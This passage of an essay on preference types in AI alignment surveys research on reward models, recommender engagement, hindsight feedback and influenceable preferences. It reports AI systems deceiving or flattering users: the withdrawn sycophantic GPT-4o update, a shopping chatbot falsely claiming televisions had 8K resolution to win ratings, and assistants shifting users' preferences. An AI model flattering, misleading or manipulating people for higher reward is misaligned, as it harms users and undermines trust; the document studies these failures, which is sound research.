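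It is hard to decide which answers to use for alignment. Many of the people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the late ones better. Their choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and transplant doctors' answers might be more stable.

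### Training data that leaves the context out

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons without recording the circumstances in which people made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the day of the week, the annotator's identity, the objective she was applying or a random error in her judgement. The type of preference behind her answer also fits the definition.

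Standard training provably produces a Borda ranking whatever the hidden context is. This ranking reflects how often an answer wins and not by how much. For example, annotators might compare three replies to a student who has written a poor essay. In 60 per cent of comparisons they judge by how pleasant a reply is to read, and in the other 40 per cent by whether they approve of it.

| Reply | Liking (60%) | Approving (40%) | Average utility | Chance of beating another reply |
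|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

The reward model learns the order in the last column, so it ranks flattery first even though flattery has the lowest average utility. More data won't help, because the annotators would make exactly the same comparisons if the approving scores were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 4 and 9. The averages would then be 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and flattery would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utility.

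Average utility isn't necessarily the right target, because it requires measuring liking and approving on the same scale, which Borda count doesn't require. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see dangers in both methods. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else, so it stops mentioning the grants, seriously harming the minority who need them. Averaging would protect that minority, but it would also give a lot of influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

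The two rankings do agree if the hidden context adds an independent random error to each option, drawn from the same distribution every time. In that case, it is safe to treat context as noise. A switch between preference types doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the flattering reply's score and raises the blunt one's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a real dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also developed models that give each answer a range of scores instead of just one, so a wide range signals a possible conflict.

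| Training data and method | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores for each answer didn't help until the researchers ranked answers by the low end of that range. This resembles taking the lowest of the dieter's three scores, except that nobody has to label the preference types first. Both methods share a weakness, since a low score on one standard can make a good answer rank poorly.

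Researchers have since looked for ways to collect the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates average utility by also using how long people take to answer, assuming that they decide faster when the difference matters more to them. If people have several types of preference, a fast answer could instead mean that the annotator went by what she enjoyed without stopping to judge. Halpern and colleagues report that even a second comparison from each annotator can help a lot. With one comparison each, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons each are enough to identify the different kinds of annotator and how common they are. The same approach might work for one person if her assistant knew which of her answers came from the same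 sitting.

Another approach is to include the context in the model. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and uses recorded facts about the context to determine how much each set counts. Because it has only a few sets, it can't fit every answer as a special case, so it avoids the worst problem with attaching a context to every preference. But it can only use a context that someone has recorded.

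Mixing contexts does no harm when they all give the same ranking. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the learned reward preserves any ranking that all the hidden contexts share. It uses this result to extract safety constraints from people who otherwise want different things. Bernheim and Rangel would keep much the same rankings. Halpern and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail in practice because a real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, so it may rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees about them.

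The simplest way to separate preference types may be to ask annotators one question about which reply they enjoyed more and another about which they approve of. That would remove one source of hidden context, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who interpret the same instructions differently may still apply different standards without anyone knowing.

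## Immediate and later preferences

Time is the most predictable of the circumstances that change the dieter's ranking of a biscuit and an apple. At ten in the evening she prefers the biscuit, and at breakfast she wishes she hadn't eaten it. A framework that divides preferences by time treats these as two types. The immediate preference is the one she acts on in the moment, and the later preference is the one she holds after considering the choice or living with its results. Researchers have tested this division on real systems more than any other, probably because website operators already record what people do in the moment and can easily ask them what they thought of it.

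### How longer visits can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps before noticing. The host could refill the bowl, thinking she loves crisps, but she may be hoping he will take it away. Online platforms can easily make the same mistake because they treat more engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, as a sign that users are getting more of what they want. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from this inference rather than from greed.

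A user of the platform sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and two parts of her decide whether she stays. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, she moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which plans ahead, decides. While system 2 is still interested, it gets an average value of v̄ from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever she could be doing instead. After each item, it stays interested with probability q.

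Her visit therefore has two phases. She spends an average of 1/(1 − q) items enjoying herself and gains v̄ − W from each. She has then had enough, but system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether she visits at all, and keeps her away if the expected value is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows what happens as p rises, with v̄ at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

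| Moreishness (p) | Average length of a visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that observes only visit length sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value. If the platform instead holds p at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.9, visits grow to the same average length of 10 items, but each is now worth 10 to her.

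Moreish content can also be better content. If v̄ is 2 + p, for example, items that appeal more to system 1 are also worth more to system 2. The user does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit lasts about 6 items and is worth 6.5 to her. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.9, where a visit lasts more than 14 items and is worth nothing to her. The platform therefore shouldn't maximize engagement, but it shouldn't remove everything moreish either, because that would leave her with 5.

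System 1 behaves much like wanting, which Berridge distinguished from pleasure. The model takes system 2's preferences to be the person's actual preferences, and its conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. Someone who stays for another twenty minutes of silly videos and enjoys them counts as losing W on each one. Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent apply here too, since the model gives no reason why system 2's preferences should take priority. The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but how often they do is an empirical question.

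### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

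Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological list. But users rated the tweets the algorithm selected only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The selected tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. By users' own ratings, then, the algorithm fell short mainly on political tweets, and even there the gap was fairly small.

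Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. From the twenty or so tweets each user had judged, they kept the ten that the user most wanted. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's timeline, but almost entirely because the simulated timeline left out tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the algorithm's timeline did, and about as much towards the other side.

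This is a problem for anyone who hopes that considered preferences will correct impulsive ones. An earlier study of Facebook supported that hope. It found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove it. They had more success when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but it added a standard that the users had not supplied.

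The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it, so users may have had few civil opponents to pick from. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They gave their opinions just after reading each tweet, so their answers were hardly any later than their clicks, though more deliberate.

### Recommending what people would like to want

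Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender that targets people's ideal preferences rather than engagement. They first showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. An "ideal" preference is one a person would like to have, so it is closer to a meta-preference than to what she would want if she were fully informed. The researchers then trained models to predict both answers for ten articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

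In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 posts. Each then got a recommendation for the article that the models predicted they would most actually want, the one the models predicted they would most ideally want, or a random one. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The table compares the two personal kinds for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they chose to, and all ratings are on a seven-point scale.

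| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service that aimed at their ideals.

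Articles chosen for actual preferences did better on wanting and liking, attracting more readers and giving more pleasure. Articles chosen for ideal preferences did better on approving, measured by whether people judged that reading had been good for them. The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips than a celebrity-style paternity scandal, and the actual-preference recommender was more likely to suggest the scandal. If liking deserves the most weight, as Sotala tentatively suggests, the scandal may well have been the better recommendation, contrary to the study's title.

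People's reports that they feel better off are also weaker evidence of benefit than actual improvements in their lives. Khambatta and colleagues trained one recommender on what people said they would ideally read, then asked them whether the article had improved their lives. Both questions invite people to answer as the person they would like to be. The experiment could not show whether anyone who read the finance tips went on to save more money. It also could not show whether people would come back, because it only asked how likely they were to do so, and the answers differed by 0.18 of a point between recommenders. A company would want to know whether people return before giving up nearly a quarter of its clicks.

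### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Developers who train chatbots on users' reactions face the same choice as platforms, and OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and withdrew it four days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

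*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's announcement about a GPT-4o update. OpenAI explains that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec, its written standard for its models, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach the models how to apply them. For this update, the company says, it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The written principles therefore gave limited protection, because the clicks could change how the model applied them.

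According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, some testers had thought before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style without explicitly mentioning sycophancy, and its other checks did not catch the problem. The company launched the new version because users in comparison tests liked it. The report adds that the new signal from thumbs ratings weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models. The testers' unease was a considered judgement, though a vague one from a few people, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the many favourable reactions from users.

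This explanation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't retrain the model without the thumbs signal to see how much difference it made. But it is what one would expect if a thumbs-up often records momentary pleasure. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could mean, for example, surveying users the next day or counting how many keep their subscriptions, and these measures might not agree.

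### Feedback after the consequences

The 2018 proposal on liking, wanting and approving suggested satisfaction in hindsight as a more complete measure. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots directly on such a measure, mainly in a simulated shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot about three products because only the chatbot can see the specifications.

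Liang and colleagues scored each conversation by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature she wanted scores −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scores 0.75. When they trained a chatbot on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

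A customer who rates the chatbot before her television arrives has to predict how good the television will be, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Suppose a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, a set without it is worth −1, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this one has it. If the chatbot tells her so, she expects a value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and buys nothing. If it exaggerates and she believes the chance is 90 per cent, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the television and gives a high rating, so training rewards the exaggeration.

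Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase and shows the result to the judge before the judge gives feedback. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so in this example it finds 8K resolution in 20 per cent of cases whatever the chatbot said. Under RLHS, exaggerating scores −0.6 on average and honesty scores 0. The simulator might be wrong about the 20 per cent, but the chatbot's claims can't increase that error, so misleading the customer doesn't improve the chatbot's score.

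In training, a larger language model played the customer, the judge and the simulator, so the chatbots learned without human feedback. To test the chatbots with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, gave each a requirement and had them shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. Participants rated the service after making their decision and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

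The chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the one trained on hindsight got nearly the same immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. On the second rating, the first chatbot fell to 2.65, while the other was almost unchanged at 3.71. The average score for what people ended up with was −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent with the first and 23 per cent with the second. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose one chatbot over the other.

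The training also had a small effect outside the shop. On a general test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700 and training on hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667, both as expected.

### What hindsight cannot settle

Hindsight works unusually well in the shopping experiment because the researchers gave participants a fixed requirement, which a television either met or didn't. The participants' second rating corrected a false belief. The dieter, by contrast, already knows what a biscuit is like, so seeing the outcome doesn't tell her whether the pleasure of eating it at night was worth the regret the next morning.

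Her answer will also depend on when she looks back. She might regret the biscuit the next morning, have forgotten it by the weekend, and at seventy wish she had worried less about what she ate. All three count as satisfaction in hindsight, and all rely on remembered pleasure, which Kahneman distinguished from pleasure felt at the time. Outcomes can also mislead, since a sensible purchase can turn out badly through bad luck. Liang and colleagues accept that one simple simulation may be inadequate for decisions whose effects unfold in several stages.

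The mathematical argument is also limited because it defines a person's utility with her preferences held fixed, so the chatbot can influence only her beliefs. Under that assumption, hindsight removes the incentive to deceive her. It doesn't remove an incentive to change what she cares about, because a person whose preferences have changed will judge the past by her new ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and calming her worries about health achieves this better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is satisfied and approves of how the assistant influenced her, but she would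 have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

### A decision process in which the person changes

The standard model of an AI agent is a Markov decision process. The agent is in some state of the world s and takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new state s′. A fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Every θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's action can change θ as well as the world:

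T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition probability is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in state of mind θ, leads to s′ and θ′. The same step can get different scores under different θ, so the designers have to choose which θ to use.

In their simplest example, a recommender system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob scores each showing at −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at 100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

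Suppose the system acts three times and shows Bob conspiracy theories each time. Scoring each showing by Bob's preferences at that moment gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Doing nothing scores 0, so by this method the system should show him the theories. Scoring all three showings by his initial preferences gives −300, and scoring them by his final preferences gives 300. All three calculations use complete and correct information about Bob.

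Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob, because he will enjoy the results |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even more readily, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can stop someone from changing her mind, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
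| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Can't help her do better than that, and can still push her in other directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still permits clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
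| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still turn the person against it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind that the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing her later evaluations, but it also keeps serving those preferences after they change. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him back if he recovers. In a subtler case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant would then have to keep encouraging him indefinitely, because it still serves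 his original ambition.

Carroll and colleagues designed the ParetoUD definition to avoid such harm. A plan qualifies only if the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. Among the plans that qualify, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, ParetoUD gives less guidance the more points of view it includes. Bob's natural self rejects every plan that includes conspiracy theories, so the system may do nothing.

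Shortening the period over which the AI plans is a partial remedy at best. Converting Bob lowers real-time reward by 100 once and raises it by 100 at each later step, so it increases the total only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose an AI can permanently change someone's preferences, and satisfying the new ones earns more real-time reward in the long run than any plan that leaves the old ones alone. An AI that maximises this reward will always have an incentive to make the change if it looks far enough ahead. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it will lose. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

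A formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities can't identify Bob's conversion as illegitimate, because the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise. His first run scores −100, but he then comes to love running and scores every later run at 100. Most people would be glad that an assistant had encouraged him. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our intuitions without changing the mathematics. To separate the two cases, a definition needs information about how the change came about, such as whether the assistant deceived the person, or about whether the person had wanted to change.

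They classify recommender systems that maximise engagement over time as serving real-time reward, and standard RLHF as closest to final reward, because people judge a model's answer after reading it. Sycophancy then looks like an attempt to influence the person judging. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On this view, asking users after three months should expose flattery that they come to resent, but it would also reward a model for making them easier to please during that time.

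These results are less discouraging than the table suggests. Carroll and colleagues show that each definition fails in at least one small, invented case, but a definition that fails in Derek's case might work well for a music service. They are cautiously optimistic, since people regularly help friends whose preferences are changing without having a theory of how to do it. Their model also has no direct way to record a preference about being influenced, such as Alice's advance instruction to ignore a later request, which was the most useful thing she told her assistant. An assistant could take such an instruction seriously without deciding that the earlier Alice is always right.

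### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the same model but divides the person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (her long-term commitments and sense of who she is) and abstract values such as security or benevolence. The dieter, for example, might want the biscuit, aim to lose five kilos, see herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and value health. The scheme divides preferences by both time and mental process, and places most of what she approves of in the upper layers.

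The AI should maximise its best estimate of her wellbeing over the whole period, subject to five constraints.

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with the result when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
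- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The proposal calls these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers impose them, so they needn't match any preference the dieter has about her own preferences.

Most of the constraints would be weak alone. Talking the dieter out of her diet would increase inner coherence, and she might endorse the result in hindsight, as Alice did. Bounded influence is supposed to prevent this. It compares her expected preferences at time t under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

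Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, and d is the distance between the two averages. The AI must keep Δ(t) below one limit at every step and keep the sum of Δ(t) over all steps below another.

Suppose the dieter's fondness for sweets would stay at 6 out of 10 without the assistant, and the assistant would lower it to 5.5, 5 and 4.5 over three months. The distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 add up to 3. A budget of 2 would forbid this even if she had asked for this help. A budget of 3 would allow it, but would also allow the assistant to make her fonder of sweets by the same amount, unless the other constraints prevented it. Because the distance is measured between averages, a policy equally likely to move her fondness to 3 or to 9 would have an average of 6 and a distance of zero, and would count as having no influence on her.

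The choice of baseline matters as much as the budget. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, but its own baseline of minimal intervention creates a similar bias towards leaving people as they are. The paper acknowledges that this is wrong for addiction and for preferences shaped by discrimination, where leaving someone alone may harm them. It suggests that some settings need a different baseline, such as a human tutor when assessing an AI tutor. Someone then has to decide which changes count as improvements, as with Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward.

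Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole, and the 2026 workshop paper offers a mathematical sketch but no experiments. It leaves open how to represent the layers, how to measure distances between preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. It cites a good deal of evidence that preferences vary in the ways it describes. For instance, in a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This supports the claim that platforms influence their users, but what people post after seeing a gloomier feed is weak evidence about their goals, identity or values.

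## Can preferences of any type represent values?

The frameworks described so far sort and measure a person's preferences, and combine them or use some to correct others. They assume that preferences, if sorted well enough, will show what the person values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, disputes this. It calls the usual approach "preferentist" and divides it into four theses.

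1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
4. It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

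Researchers who accept the first thesis usually allow for random error. In their standard model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility she expects from c and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If leaving the biscuits is worth 2 to the dieter, eating them is worth 1, and β is 1, she leaves them 73 per cent of the time. No positive β brings that below half. If she eats them most evenings, the model has to conclude that she values eating them more.

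Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to explain people's mistakes by their limited time, memory and attention, an approach called resource rationality. It gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. It may also provide the assumption about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. It seems less useful for explaining the dieter, who still eats biscuits despite having had years to think about the choice.

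"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against treating expected utility maximisation as the standard of rationality, because rational agents needn't have complete preferences and almost any behaviour meets the standard anyway. For example, a machine that never does anything maximises a utility function that rewards doing nothing. The theory also provides no way to judge which preferences are worth having. The paper also objects to defining alignment as satisfying a person's preferences. Preferences change and are shaped by the norms of the people around us, so the aim of satisfying them often doesn't determine a single course of action.

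The fourth objection uses a hypothetical survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories. The survey may fairly measure what users would enjoy, but it doesn't measure whether they think the chatbot should exist, and it leaves out the copyright holders. This objection relies on a distinction between two types of preference, what pleases people and what they judge right overall.

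### How common the approach is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers assume about values. They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

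| What the paper does | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Doesn't say whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values without their social context | 66% | 53% |
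| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51% |

The last two rows are weak evidence, because the annotators often disagreed about them. The sampling also biases the survey towards the result, because one of the four starting papers is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and papers that cite it are more likely than most to use preferences. The survey is good evidence about research that builds on RLHF, but it would have missed much of the other work on value learning.

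### What a ranking leaves out

Philosophers call an evaluative word thin if it does little more than praise or condemn, as "good" does, and thick if it also describes, as "honest" and "healthy" do. "Preferred" is very thin. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that it can mean that someone is disposed to choose a thing, likes it more, or judges it better overall. These meanings are close to wanting, liking and approving. Separating them into types of preference removes the ambiguity, but each type still only ranks options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking.

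Suppose the dieter's approval score is 6 for an apple and 2 for a biscuit. She might be protecting her health, keeping a promise to her sister that they would both give up sweets, or trying to become someone who can resist temptation. A doctor then offers her a pill that makes biscuits harmless. If her reason was health, she can now eat them. If it was the promise, the pill makes no difference, and if it was self-control, she may not want to take it. Her scores are the same in all three cases, so the assistant couldn't work out which reason she had, even if it also knew her scores for liking and wanting.

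This is the most serious objection to preference types because it applies to each type before anyone combines them. It applies less to Armstrong's partial preferences, because the mental model she uses to make a comparison might include her sister.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, called evaluate, commensurate and decide. First, a person rates the options by separate concepts, such as health and loyalty. Next, she weighs the ratings against one another as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation and may leave some options unranked. Then she acts on the ranking she has. The second stage produces her preferences, so they are evidence of her values, norms and reasons. An assistant could try to infer these from her preferences, but it would be a mistake to make satisfying the preferences the goal.

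Unlike the 2018 proposal, this model doesn't limit everyone to the same three ratings, doesn't always produce a total, and allows much more complicated ratings. To judge whether an act was helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. An assistant therefore can't measure helpfulness directly, as it could the sugar content of a biscuit. Language models may supply some of this understanding, since they learn from human writing how people use words like "helpful". The paper proposes this model of values but doesn't test it.

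### Choices that a small improvement doesn't settle

Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country with no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

The usual way to distinguish such cases from indifference is the small-improvement argument. Ruth Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) illustrates it with a choice between donating to Oxfam and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Suppose neither donation seems better than the other. If they were equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose the malaria donation would pay for 100 more mosquito nets. It is better than it was, but it still may not seem better than the Oxfam donation. In that case, the original donations weren't equal.

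No utility function can represent these preferences. Let A be Oxfam, B the original malaria donation and B⁺ the improved one. If neither A nor B is better, then u(A) = u(B). Since B⁺ is better than B, u(B⁺) > u(B). It follows that u(B⁺) > u(A), so the function ranks the improved donation above Oxfam even though the donor does not.

Sometimes neither of two options seems better, and slightly improving one doesn't settle the choice. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. It holds between very different options that are each better in some respects and about as good overall. Chang rejects three other explanations. The first is that the chooser lacks information, but a person who knows how jasmine tea and rooibos taste to her can still judge that neither is better and that a slightly nicer jasmine wouldn't settle it. The second is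 that "better" is vague. An arbitrary decision about what a word means can settle vagueness, but a judge shouldn't decide a foster placement by tossing a coin. The third is that the options can't be compared at all, but then there would be nothing to reason about, and people reason about such choices all the time.

The argument is stronger against equality than for parity. A coin toss might be wrong in a foster case because of what a judge owes the child, however the two homes compare. The tea drinker might be bad at noticing small differences. But the assistant has the same problem under any of these explanations, because a single number would hide a gap in the person's ranking. Chang similarly argues that a system with four relations could be useful even if her account of the fourth is wrong.

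Keeping preference types separate preserves some of these gaps, but adding up their scores removes them. Suppose a slice of cake scores 8 for liking and 2 for approving, a slightly better cake scores 8.1 and 2, and a walk scores 2 and 8. Both cakes score higher than the walk on liking and lower on approving, so an assistant that keeps the scores separate can treat the choice as open. If it adds them, the first cake ties with the walk at 10, but the better cake gets 10.1, so the assistant chooses the better cake over the walk.

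However, the two teas differ only in how much she likes them. Hard choices also arise within approval alone, for example when honesty conflicts with kindness. Giving each option one score per type, as the 2018 proposal does, already hides these hard choices.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a simple way for a person with gaps in her preferences to avoid exploitation, which is never to accept something worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she prefers one cake to another but has no preference between either cake and a walk. Without the rule, she might swap the better cake for the walk, then the walk for the worse cake, and end up with something worse than she started with. With the rule, she would refuse the second swap. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness relies on assumptions that exclude this rule.

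Incomplete preferences could also make an AI safer. Suppose an assistant tries to maximise its total points, and earns 10 whenever it makes toast on request and 4 whenever it plans a dinner party. It then has a reason to talk its owner out of dinner parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences about how to do each task but none about which task its owner sets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

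### What Chang would have a machine do

Chang thinks current AI design makes two mistakes about values. It assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and it pursues a value through a measurable substitute that has no value in it. For example, Amazon trained a recruitment system to find the best applicants, using data on the people it had hired before. They were mostly men, so the system marked down applications that mentioned things like captaining a women's chess club.

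She proposes many small systems, each for choices in which the same things matter. They would process judgements about values and pass hard cases to people. Suppose a hiring system finds two leading candidates on a par. Arun is very productive but a poor problem-solver, and Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The hiring committee can respond in two ways.

- It can commit, which means deciding that the firm will stand behind productivity. The system then raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, leaves its earlier rankings alone, and applies the new weight to later applicants.
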